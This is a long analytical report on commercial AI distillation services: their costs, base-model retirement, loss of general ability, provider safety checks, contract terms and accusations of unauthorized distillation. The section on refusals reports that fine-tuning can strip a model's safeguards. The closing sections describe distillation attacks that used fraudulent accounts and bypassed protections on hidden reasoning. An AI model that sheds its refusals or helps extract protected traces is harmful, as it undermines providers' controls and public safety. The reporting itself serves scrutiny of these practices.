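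The saving depends on what the retailer would use otherwise, which could be the teacher or any other model that answers the tickets well enough. The table uses US prices from Amazon's list and keeps the $2,000 set-up cost.

| Model the retailer would otherwise use | Cost of 1,000 tickets | Tickets to break even | Time at 5,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | $15.00 | 134,000 | 6 months |
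| Grok 4.3 | $2.00 | 1.04 million | 4 years |
| GLM 5 | $1.96 | 1.06 million | 4 years |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.26 | 10.9 million | 42 years |
| Gemma 4 E2B | $0.06 | Never | Never |

The student pays off quickly only against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, an old model that Amazon keeps available at a special price. It takes four years to pay off against Grok 4.3 or GLM 5, both large general models. Gemma 4 E2B is slightly cheaper than the student, so distillation would lose money from the first request if Gemma answered the tickets well with only a prompt.

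These prices don't measure quality, and Gemma 4 E2B's replies might be poor and the student's excellent. It makes sense to try the cheap general models before training anything, because running 500 tickets through Gemma 4 31B would cost 13 cents. The retailer would still need people to read the replies, but it would need them to evaluate a student too.

Even a small saving is worthwhile at high volume. A company with a million tickets a day would save $183 a day by using a distilled Nova Micro instead of Gemma 4 31B, and would recover the $2,000 in 11 days. The rapid fall in the price of general models is therefore mainly a problem for small customers, whom the providers hoped to attract by making distillation easy.

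Customers can also cut the cost of a large model without training anything. Amazon charges them half price for many models when they submit requests in batches and wait for the results. If the teacher's price falls from 1 cent to half a cent and the student's price stays the same, the break-even point in the first example rises from 267,000 requests to 800,000.

Bedrock can also route easy requests to a smaller model in the same family, which Amazon says cuts costs by up to 30 per cent. Amazon charges $1 per 1,000 requests for the routing. If the 30 per cent doesn't include this fee, routing saves money only on requests that would otherwise cost more than a third of a cent.

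### When the student's base model retires

The student also has to last long enough to break even. If it handles *w* requests a week, it must last at least

$$\frac{F}{w\,(c_T - c_S)}$$

weeks. For the retailer in the first example that is 53 weeks, and some students have had much less time than that. The table below applies the retailer's saving of $37.50 a week and set-up cost of $2,000 to models that OpenAI and Amazon have retired or are about to retire.

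| Student's base model | Start of use | Shutdown | Weeks of use | Saving minus set-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1 October 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 119 | +$2,473 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 May 2025 | 7 July 2026 | 62 | +$314 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 January 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 27 | −$998 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7 May 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 36 | −$650 |

The first two rows are the best cases, because they assume the customer trained and started using the student on the day the service offered it. A customer who needed two months to prepare the data for Llama 3.2 3B would have lost money. The last row starts on the day OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning platform, when existing customers could still train models.

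A student can also lose its value before it stops working. Suppose that after six months a new general model answers the tickets as well as the student at the same price. The retailer could then save as much without the student, so distillation has earned the retailer only 26 weeks of savings, or $975 of the $2,000. This makes it risky to distill into an old model, such as the remaining Nova students on Bedrock or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

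Replacing a student should cost less than making the first, because the customer already has a test, a set of prompts and perhaps the teacher's answers. Docusign is on its seventh generation of models and still uses its lawyers' guidelines, which it keeps revising. If half of the retailer's $2,000 paid for reusable work, the second student would break even after about 27 weeks.

Customers of Google's service for open models keep the teacher's answers and could train a later student on them. A customer who relied entirely on Google's Gemini service, or on OpenAI's or Microsoft's, might have to pay for the teacher's answers again for each new student.

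### When a teacher is worth its cost

A teacher whose answers can train several students is a better investment than one that trains a single student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked this out for the earlier stage at which a developer builds a model from scratch. Most of them worked at Apple. They trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and compared distillation with ordinary training on the same amount of computation. They approximate the total computation as

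$$C \approx 3f(N_S)D_S + f(N_T)\,(a D_S + 3b D_T)$$

Here *f(N)* is the computation that a model with *N* parameters needs to process one token. *N_S* and *N_T* are the sizes of the student and the teacher, and *D_S* and *D_T* are the numbers of tokens on which they train. The first term is the computation for training the student. The second is the computation for the teacher, where *a* is 1 if the developer has to pay to run the teacher and 0 otherwise, and *b* is 1 if the developer has to pay to train it and 0 otherwise.

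Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer who needs only one student and has no teacher should train the small model directly. If a teacher already exists or will have other uses, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training for the same amount of computation, up to a limit that is higher for larger students. With more computation than that, ordinary training does at least as well.

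A customer of a distillation service is in the favourable position, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The customer pays only for the teacher's answers, because the provider has already trained the teacher and spreads that cost over everyone who uses it.

Running the teacher can still take more computation than training the student. If computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, Llama 405B uses 45 times as much computation to process a token as Llama 3B uses to train on it. When the student trains on the teacher's written answers, the teacher only has to generate each answer once, so four passes over the data reduce the ratio to about 11.

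The exact limits that Busbridge and colleagues found don't apply to these services, because the students in their study learned from the teacher's probabilities and were tested on predicting ordinary web text, not on answering support tickets. But the study's comparison with ordinary training matters to customers who already have plenty of correct answers, as OpenAI did in its wine example. These customers should train one student on the correct answers and another on the teacher's, then compare the two.

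Busbridge and colleagues also found that as a teacher improves, it becomes harder for the student to imitate, and eventually the student's performance declines. If the same is true of fine-tuning, the most capable teacher may not be worth its higher price. AWS advises customers to compare several teachers' answers, but that wouldn't reveal this problem. The customer would have to train a student from each teacher and compare the students. This adds to the set-up cost, so it makes most sense for customers with enough requests to recover that cost.

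## How narrow is the model a customer gets?

Every student in these services starts as a general model, such as GPT-4o mini, Nova Micro, a small Llama or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Distillation makes it better at the customer's task and often worse at others. It may lose none of its other abilities or nearly all of them, and some of what it loses is easy to restore. The retailer's student therefore handles tickets best, but it will still attempt almost anything a user asks. OpenAI and Amazon describe no way to confine it to tickets.

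### Specialized and restricted models

A student model is usually specialized but not restricted, meaning that it is better at one task than a general model of its size but can still do other tasks. A chess program from the 1990s was both specialized and restricted, because its programmers wrote it only to play chess.

The difference comes from the training loss, which depends only on the replies to tickets. The student may get worse at chemistry and French because the same parameters are used for many tasks, but this would be a side effect that the training doesn't measure.

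Some services also change very little of the model. Microsoft fine-tunes with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, or 0.8 per cent as many. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, so anyone who can remove them gets the original general model back. But a small change to the parameters can still have a large effect on what the model does.

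### How much other ability survives

The experiment closest to the retailer's situation is in *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence*, a March 2026 post from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that HKU SPACE has copied. An AWS team trained two models to sort customer comments into 1,420 categories, such as the clarity of a camera's night vision, using 14,511 comments and adjusting all the parameters. The team then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from the humanities to the hard sciences.

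| Model | Training data | Sorting comments (F1) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | None | 0.39 | 75% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Comments only | 0.55 | 47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 75% comments, 25% general data | 0.50 | 74% |
| Qwen3-30B | Comments only | 0.55 | 0.4% |

This was ordinary fine-tuning, not a Bedrock distillation job, but in both cases the model learns to reproduce a set of answers. Training on comments alone cut Nova's MMLU score by more than a third. Mixing in general data prevented nearly all of that loss but lowered the model's score on the comments by about five points.

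Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, used LoRA to train two small open-weight models on narrow tasks, then ran 15 general tests. In 12 of the tests the model only had to pick an answer. In the other three it had to write one: solutions to maths problems in MATH, and short programs in HumanEval and MBPP. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

| Trained to | Picking answers (average of 12 tests) | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
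|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no extra training) | 65.8 | 39.3 | 56.1 | 63.8 |
| Classify contract clauses | 61.3 | 3.6 | 22.0 | 28.8 |
| Classify requests to a voice assistant | 57.6 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Answer questions about a passage | 66.9 | 33.4 | 51.8 | 58.8 |

The model that classified voice requests could still pick answers fairly well but could hardly write a program or solve a maths problem. Training on questions about a passage did much less harm, perhaps because the answers vary more than a handful of labels do. But the damage doesn't depend on the task alone, since the second model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 19.9 per cent to zero on MATH after training on the same passages.

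The largest losses appear in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), which compares 19 fine-tuned models with the general models they came from. Sixteen were popular mathematics and programming models from Hugging Face, and the researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a meal. General abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points across 11 measures. The two for nutrition fell by more than 75 points each, and without them the average drop is about 24 points.

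Training the nutrition models on English descriptions of meals roughly halved their average error. But they then recognized prompts unrelated to food only 22.6 per cent of the time, down from 98.8, and one model gave a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!". When the description wasn't in English, they nearly always failed to answer in the user's language. If the retailer's student is trained only on English tickets, it might similarly reply in English to a Spanish customer, or apologize for a late delivery to someone who asked about opening hours.

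Other researchers have found much less damage. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models before and after further training. They checked each question separately, because a model can forget some answers and learn others without any change in its average. For a test with *k* options per question, they measured forgetting as

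$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\ 0\right)$$

*F* is the share of questions the model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and *a* is its accuracy before or after. The subtracted term estimates how much of *F* comes from lucky guesses that later failed. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right both times, but loses ten answers and gains ten others. Its accuracy is 90 per cent both times. *F* is 10 per cent and the correction is 1.3 percentage points, so the model has forgotten the answers to about 8.7 per cent of the questions.

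Even by this stricter measure, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and it tended to be lower in larger models. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) tested medical models on general German-language benchmarks and found no serious forgetting and, in several cases, small improvements.

The breadth of the training data probably explains much of the disagreement. Harmon and colleagues studied widely used training recipes, which cover far more than one company's tickets, and Amazon's general data had a large effect in the same direction. The training method also matters. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), a study of models for industrial reports, cites earlier findings that LoRA tends to preserve more than full fine-tuning, but concludes that nobody can predict the loss from the method alone. The *HyperRepair* results support this, since those models used LoRA and some still scored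 zero. None of these experiments tested a student from a commercial distillation service, so the retailer would have to measure its own.

### Missing or merely unused?

A low score doesn't always mean that a model has lost an ability. After training on customer comments, Qwen3-30B scored 0.4 per cent on MMLU, where guessing among four options would score about 25 per cent. The published sample of its output shows why. The model answered an algebra question with a record like those it had written for comments, including a field that gave the question's emotion as "neutral". The test therefore couldn't measure whether the model still knew any algebra.

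Tang, Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that the ability can survive. They attached a correcting network, 0.13 per cent of the model's size, to each damaged model without changing its parameters. Another network generated this correction from the changes in the model's internal activity, without training on the model being repaired. The Qwen model that classified voice requests rose from zero to 35.8 per cent on MATH, close to its original 39.3. Its programming scores recovered less, to 36.0 and 23.2 per cent.

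The correction may have added some ability of its own, because the researchers developed it with labeled examples of general tasks. Some of the repaired models beat the original on certain tests. But such a small network is unlikely to have contained most of the mathematical ability. More probably, the model had learned to answer everything with a label, and the correction undid that.

A dormant ability is not much better than an active one for the in-house proposal, because people who wanted to use a released student for something else would have a reason to restore it. This would be easiest if they could download the student's weights, but Amazon also lets customers train a distilled model again.

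### What a restricted model would take

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked how a developer could make a model that is strong at one thing and weak at the rest. One reason they give is safety, since a narrow system may have fewer dangerous capabilities. They also note that today's specialized models are typically fine-tuned general models.

Starting from a general model may be necessary for some tasks. In one experiment, small neural networks were trained to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string of zeros and ones was odd. Four easy tasks used four positions each, and a hard task used all 16 of those positions. Of 40 networks trained on the hard task alone, none had learned it after two billion examples. When the training also included the easy tasks, 27 of 40 learned it, usually within 200 million examples. The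 easy tasks supplied intermediate steps that the hard task needed.

Removing the extra skills afterwards is also difficult. Michaud and colleagues took a network that had learned two unrelated groups of tasks and deleted as many neurons as they could without ruining its performance on one group. A little retraining could often restore some of its skill at the other group, because the two groups shared neurons. Removal worked much better when they first trained the network with a penalty that pushed whole groups of parameters towards zero. They call the task contrived, and the results may not carry over to large models. But in their tests on language models, methods that delete parts of the network seemed to do better than distillation at producing small, narrow systems.

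A developer who wanted restricted students would therefore need an extra step, which OpenAI and Amazon do not document for their services. Amazon instead sells a way to keep a tuned Nova model broadly capable. AWS's *Nova Data Mixing* explains how customers can add Amazon's own examples of code, mathematics, conversation and planning to their training data. In its post on customer comments, AWS reasons that other teams will want the same model to draft replies and analyse data.

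Drexler expected developers to strip out abilities that a task didn't need, but these customers consider losing them a defect.

### How much comes from the teacher?

A student could also be broad because it copied the teacher's general ability. In 2023 many developers hoped to reproduce ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and a large collection of ChatGPT answers, many from conversations people posted online.

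The imitation models learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but not its knowledge. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, programming and factual questions, the imitation models did no better than the base models they were built from, and sometimes worse. One model's explanation of a reinforcement learning technique had ChatGPT's opening overview, list and closing summary, but its content was entirely wrong.

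Copying a single task, which is the kind of copying the distillation services sell, worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia, and models trained on these quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions.

Gudibande and colleagues thought that copying ChatGPT broadly would require far more varied data or a stronger starting model. Developers have since gained both, as well as reasoning traces to train on. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained open Qwen and Llama models on the output of its large reasoning model R1. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained this way improved greatly in mathematics and logic and forgot little overall, although they lost a moderate amount of general knowledge and more cultural knowledge. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer questions at all, since the starting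 models had not yet been trained to do so.

The mathematics models that Tang, Hua and colleagues collected show a similar pattern. Training on reasoning traces raised their average score on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, from 11.3 to 56.0 per cent, while their score for following formatting instructions fell from 71.3 to 52.7. Copied reasoning can transfer more than style, but the gains are concentrated in the subjects that the traces cover.

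The retailer's student probably learns little from the teacher beyond how to handle tickets. Its grasp of chemistry is the same as the small model's before training, or worse if training damaged it. A customer who gave Google's service 50,000 varied reasoning problems would be more likely to transfer general skills, because that service trains students on the teacher's traces.

### Refusals and safety checks

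Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In a January 2024 policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported that training on a little harmful material made models more willing to help with many other kinds of harmful request. It concluded that such training broadly removes a model's safeguards and exposes behaviour that was already there. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to weaken refusals too, since AWS says that mixing in general data helps to preserve "safety benefits", among other things.

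OpenAI and Microsoft test student models before customers can use them. OpenAI assesses each trained model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, propaganda and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. It also advises customers to run their own safety evaluations, because its categories may not cover everything that matters for their use.

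Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks on fine-tuning jobs. Before training, software scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds material above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too common. Customers can't change the thresholds, and Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail. These checks presumably apply to distilled students too, because Microsoft runs distillation through its ordinary fine-tuning system.

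Thread titles on the OpenAI community forum suggest that OpenAI also screens training files, and that one of its tests is called "refusals_v3", which presumably measures whether a model still refuses. The tests can be unreliable. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer described training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses. The model failed the safety tests, and so did a new model trained with the same data and settings as one that had passed earlier. A reply on the thread said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

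Amazon's overview of distillation mentions no safety test of the finished student.

These checks screen for harmful answers and don't measure how much the model can do. A student that can answer tickets, write sonnets and solve equations would pass as long as it was polite and refused the requests it should refuse. The checks give the developer some oversight of students, which counts towards the third test for in-house production, but they don't make students narrow.

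### Who keeps the student to its task?

OpenAI tells customers to call a finished student "just as you would an OpenAI base model". The customer puts the student's name in the request and can send any prompt. AWS writes that distillation improves a student "for a specific use case", a phrase that doesn't limit the student to that use case. Neither company describes a filter that rejects prompts outside the task.

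The customer's own software usually limits what the student is used for. The retailer's website takes a message from the support form, adds instructions, and sends both to the student. Shoppers see only a tool for answering tickets, so the student looks like a specialist to them. But a shopper could type a request for essay help into the form, and an employee with API access could skip the form.

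The retailer could add a filter that checks whether each message concerns an order. It could also add off-topic messages to the training data, paired with polite refusals. Judging by the nutrition models, this would probably be worthwhile, since a student trained only on tickets may treat every message as one. Neither measure removes the student's underlying abilities, but a student that declines off-topic requests is harder to misuse by accident.

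Google Cloud's service for open models gives the customer the least help with keeping the student narrow, because the customer can export the student's weights. If the retailer passed those weights to someone else, the new owner would get them without the support form or the filter and could train the student to do something else.

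## What may customers do with the outputs and the student?

An OpenAI customer owns the answers it buys and may use them to train an OpenAI model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but its contract forbids using them to train a competing model. Anthropic and Google also forbid customers to train competing models, whereas Meta's licence for its later Llama models allows it.

Customers have a weaker claim to the student than to the outputs. Providers usually give a customer exclusive use of the student but host it themselves, so it works only as long as the provider keeps the student's base model running.

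### The terms compared

The Llama column covers versions 3.1 to 3.3, which Bedrock has used as teachers and students.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Amazon Bedrock | Llama licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May outputs train another model? | Yes for OpenAI's own models and in-house classifiers, no for competing models | Not a competing model, unless Anthropic approves | Not a model that competes with Gemini | In Bedrock, only a student from the teacher's maker. Elsewhere, the maker's terms apply | Yes, but if the customer releases the model, its name must begin with "Llama" |
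| What counts as competing? | A model intended as an alternative to or substitute for OpenAI's | A rival to Anthropic's products or services | A rival to Google's Gemini services | Depends on the maker's terms | No ban on competing models |
| Who owns the student? | Not stated, but the customer has exclusive use | No distillation service | The customer holds the weights of an open-weight student | The customer has exclusive use | The customer owns its changes, and Meta owns the original |
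| Can the customer download its weights? | No | No distillation service | Only for open-weight students | Apparently not | Yes, if the customer trains it outside a closed platform |
| What if the base model retires? | The student stops working | No distillation service | A Gemini student presumably stops, but an exported one keeps working | The customer must move to another model by the shutdown date | A downloaded student keeps working |

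Anthropic's column is thin because the company sells no distillation service of its own, and distillation of its models on Bedrock is unavailable.

Meta was stricter at first. Its licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade customers to use outputs to improve any language model outside the Llama family. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta dropped that rule and instead asked customers to credit Llama in the new model's name. To guard against large rivals, it still requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model to get permission before using it.

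The licence only helps a customer who has the weights. A company that distills one Llama model into another on Bedrock apparently can't download the student, although Meta's licence would let the company run it anywhere. To get a copy, the company would have to download the base model from Meta and do the training itself.

Bedrock requires the teacher and student to come from the same provider. This may also be for contractual reasons, since most of these terms forbid customers to train a rival company's model on the teacher's answers.

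A provider can waive its own ban. Google's terms for the Gemini API forbid customers from developing competing models, but Google's first distillation interface used Gemini to train Gemma, whose weights anyone may download.

### Owning the answers, renting the student

OpenAI's Services Agreement, the contract for business customers, gives the customer ownership of all output but reserves OpenAI's rights in the services themselves. The May 2025 version doesn't specify whether a fine-tuned model counts as output or as part of the services, and neither do OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November.

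A customer could argue that the student is an output. The contract defines output as whatever the services produce from the customer's input, and OpenAI's training service arguably produces the student from the customer's file. But this argument would probably gain the customer little, because the student consists mostly of a model that OpenAI built, and OpenAI doesn't hand over the weights.

OpenAI promises not to share a customer's fine-tuned model with other customers or use it to train other models, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. For most purposes this matters more than formal ownership, because the retailer's main worry would be a rival shop getting a model trained on the retailer's tickets.

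The promise doesn't help when OpenAI retires the base model. The retailer couldn't take its student elsewhere, though it could leave OpenAI over the loss. A customer may end the contract with 30 days' notice if OpenAI makes a change that materially reduces what its services can do, but the customer must decide within five business days of hearing about the change. A customer who had committed to a minimum spend might still owe the rest of it.

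A customer that leaves OpenAI could keep the outputs if it saved copies in time. OpenAI normally deletes a customer's inputs and outputs within 30 days of the end of the contract.

A retailer that has exported a Qwen student from Google's service for open models can keep using it no matter what Google retires. The retailer has to run the student itself or pay another company to run it, and the student's own licence still applies.

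### OpenAI's new policy

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI published new training rules, which took effect on 20 November. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit customers from using its models or their outputs to supply training material for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services".

The ban covers more than copying answers. A customer building such a model also may not use GPT to write practice tasks, scoring guides or simulated environments for reinforcement learning. It may not use GPT to label, score, rank or correct the model's attempts, or to choose training examples. A company would break the rule if its staff wrote every training answer for a rival chatbot and then used a GPT model to weed out the bad ones, even though the chatbot would never train on GPT's text.

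The rule also applies to work customers do for others, even if they never train a model themselves. It covers outputs that a company collected for one purpose and later supplied for another. For example, the retailer would break the rule by selling its archive of GPT-written replies to a company building a rival to ChatGPT.

OpenAI separately forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning", its name for the reasoning traces it hides, through unauthorized access, reverse engineering or bypassing its safeguards.

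The last major change is that companies now need OpenAI's advance approval to give other people direct access to its models. Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, describes these companies as model routers and AI gateways. A company that only uses a model inside its own product doesn't need approval, so the retailer's ticket tool is unaffected.

### Does the policy allow OpenAI's own distillation?

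It does, although OpenAI never mentions its distillation service by name. The training rules end with an exemption for anything that the customer's agreement expressly permits, including a "Permitted Exception" under the Services Agreement. That agreement lists two such exceptions:

- The customer may use outputs to build models that mainly classify or organize data, as long as it doesn't distribute them or sell access to them.
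- The customer may use outputs to fine-tune or customize models that OpenAI offers through its own services.

The second exception covers the whole distillation workflow. A customer could save GPT-4o's answers and train GPT-4o mini on them, because OpenAI offered GPT-4o mini for fine-tuning. Even if the policy conflicted with the agreement, the agreement would take precedence.

Both exceptions were in OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) more than a year before OpenAI launched its distillation service. The ban itself was once narrower. OpenAI's *Enterprise agreement*, an earlier contract, only prohibited customers from developing "foundation models or other large scale models" that competed with OpenAI, so it probably did not cover a small model for answering tickets.

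OpenAI describes the November rules as a clarification, which is partly fair. A label or score from GPT is an output, so the older ban on using outputs to develop competing models arguably covered it already. But "substitute" could mean more than "competitor". The retailer sells household goods and doesn't compete with OpenAI, but it wants a small model that will replace GPT-4o for answering tickets. On a literal reading, that model is a substitute.

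OpenAI probably has rival AI developers in mind, not retailers. It says customers may still use its models for product development within the rules, and it can grant individual partners exceptions to some of its policies. A cautious company would still want written permission before training a Qwen model on GPT's replies.

Under OpenAI's Services Agreement, policy updates generally don't apply to an order form that OpenAI and the customer signed before OpenAI gave notice of the change. A large company with a negotiated contract may therefore keep the older policy until the contract renews, while a company that signed up through the website gets the new one.

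### The same answers, inside and outside

The retailer's saved replies show how much depends on where the training takes place and who uses the result.

| What the retailer does with GPT's answers | Position under OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|
| Trains GPT-4.1 mini on OpenAI's platform to write replies | Allowed, while OpenAI still offers training |
| Trains an open-weight model to sort its own tickets by department | Allowed |
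| Sells that sorting model to other shops | No longer covered by the exception, so a breach if the model competes with OpenAI's |
| Trains an open-weight model to write its own replies | Unclear: a breach if the model counts as a substitute |
| Trains a general chatbot and sells it | A breach |

The first and fourth rows involve the same prompts and answers and nearly the same method. In the first, OpenAI charges for the training and for every reply the student generates afterwards, while in the fourth it earns nothing after selling the teacher's answers.

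The exception in the first row, for fine-tuning OpenAI's models, is the main permitted use. It will cover almost nothing once OpenAI's remaining customers lose access to training on 6 January 2027, unless OpenAI offers another way to customize its models. OpenAI will still sell the teacher's answers and the ban will stay in place, so the only models that customers will clearly be allowed to train on those answers are in-house classifiers and models that don't compete with or replace OpenAI's.

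The consequences for a customer that breaks the rules depend on its size and intentions. OpenAI may suspend the customer's access, and may ask a court to stop the unauthorized use instead of going to arbitration. The contract generally prevents either side from claiming indirect losses such as lost profits, but this doesn't protect a customer that breaks the restrictions on use.

Total damages normally can't exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For the retailer, whose teacher cost about $221 a month, that would be roughly $2,650. But the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and knowingly training a rival model on GPT's answers might well count as wilful misconduct. For most small customers, losing access would be a more serious risk than damages.

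### Disputes over unauthorized distillation

The providers have complained about other AI developers, not customers like the retailer. OpenAI and others accused Chinese companies of distilling American models as early as January 2025, after the release of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. David Sacks, then the White House's official for AI and cryptocurrency, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had done so, according to Infobae.

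The most detailed accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic alleged that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had identified each company with high confidence and that all three sought Claude's strongest abilities, such as programming and using software tools.

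The numbers differ greatly between the companies:

| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Compared with Google's largest permitted distillation job |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.6 times as many |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 14 times |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 52 times |

The last column compares the exchanges with the 250,000 answers that an approved Google customer can get from 50,000 prompts at the maximum of five answers each. The comparison is rough because an exchange with Claude may be longer or shorter than one of those answers. DeepSeek's alleged total would fit into a single job on a commercial service, so at that size, the number of answers doesn't distinguish misuse from an ordinary purchase. Anthropic objects to who used the answers, what they used them for, and their lack of permission.

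According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic also accused Alibaba in June of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Alibaba makes the Qwen models that Google offers as students.

On 30 September OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, an account of attempts in July to obtain hidden reasoning traces. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later found related activity among more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. It said it had stopped the activity by 28 July. It attributed a core group of the users to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that everyone involved was working together.

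Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI also didn't say how often the attempts succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

Moonshot denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it was "too early" then to judge whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models, according to Tom's Hardware. The denial came before OpenAI's disclosure and concerned a different accusation. People linked to Moonshot could have tried to obtain traces in July even if K3 was not made by distillation.

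### Anthropic's reported reduction

On 12 October Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens because of new safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

The claim covers only Claude's reasoning traces, which Anthropic considers the most valuable data for distillation. It doesn't show how much distillers still learn from Claude's ordinary answers.

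The figures are also based on Anthropic's internal evaluations, and Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the safeguards will work against new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. No outsider appears to have checked the figures.

The safeguards also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic says that fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless requests trigger them. If that rate applied evenly to all kinds of request, a company that sent Claude 22,000 tickets a month would lose fewer than 22 replies. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude writes no answer. Clubic reports that several developers had to change their software to fit the new limits.

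In the same announcement, Anthropic accused Z.ai of trying to distill Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. Google's distillation service for open models uses the previous version, GLM 5.2, as its teacher. The reported accusation concerns only GLM-5.3. If Google switched to that model, its customers might be paying to train students on abilities that Anthropic says came partly from Claude.

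### Security and market position

Anthropic and OpenAI both defend their limits on security grounds. Anthropic argues that American companies build in protections against misuse, such as developing bioweapons or attacking computer systems, and that a developer that copies a model's abilities without permission is unlikely to copy those protections. The developer may then supply the new model to an army or a surveillance agency, or publish the weights, after which no government can control who uses the model. OpenAI makes much the same argument and adds that the risk grows as models become more capable in fields with both civilian and military uses.

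The point about protections is convincing because some of them aren't part of the model. Filters that block dangerous requests and systems that ban abusive accounts are separate software, so a student can't acquire them by imitating the teacher's answers. Even a student that learned to refuse some requests could stop refusing them after further training.

Anthropic's best example is GLM-5.3. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic points to an assessment by the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber operations. The assessment shows that a widely available model can be dangerous, but as reported it doesn't show how much of that ability came from Claude.

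The security case is weakest on how much distillation contributes to the threat. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find this out before they commit to new restrictions. Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but its counts of the exchanges those companies collected don't measure how much the exchanges improved their models.

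Distillation probably does help a rival, and traces probably help more than answers do, judging by the contrast between the early imitations of ChatGPT and later models that trained on reasoning traces. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is also why Google stopped showing Gemini's traces to users. (Google's distillation service still trains students on them.)

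The companies' own statements support the objection that these limits protect their market position. In 2024, OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding o1's reasoning. Anthropic complains that distillation lets competitors acquire its abilities "at a fraction of the cost", which would hurt its business even if every copy were safe.

OpenAI's terms also support the objection. They ban training a model that competes with or replaces OpenAI's own, even if the student is harmless and refuses everything its teacher refuses. The exception for classifiers ends when the customer sells the classifier, although selling a tool that sorts support tickets does little to make it more dangerous.

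Some of the rules make sense for security. OpenAI tests students hosted on its own platform for harmful answers and can switch them off, which it can't do with a model on someone else's hardware. Anthropic says it has given up significant revenue by blocking distillers. That is some evidence of a motive beyond immediate sales, though a company might also do this to keep its lead over competitors.

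The two motives lead to the same rule when a rival developer copies a frontier model's reasoning and publishes the result, but to different rules for the retailer. A small model that drafts replies about late deliveries poses almost no security risk, wherever the retailer trains it, so banning it would mainly protect OpenAI's sales.

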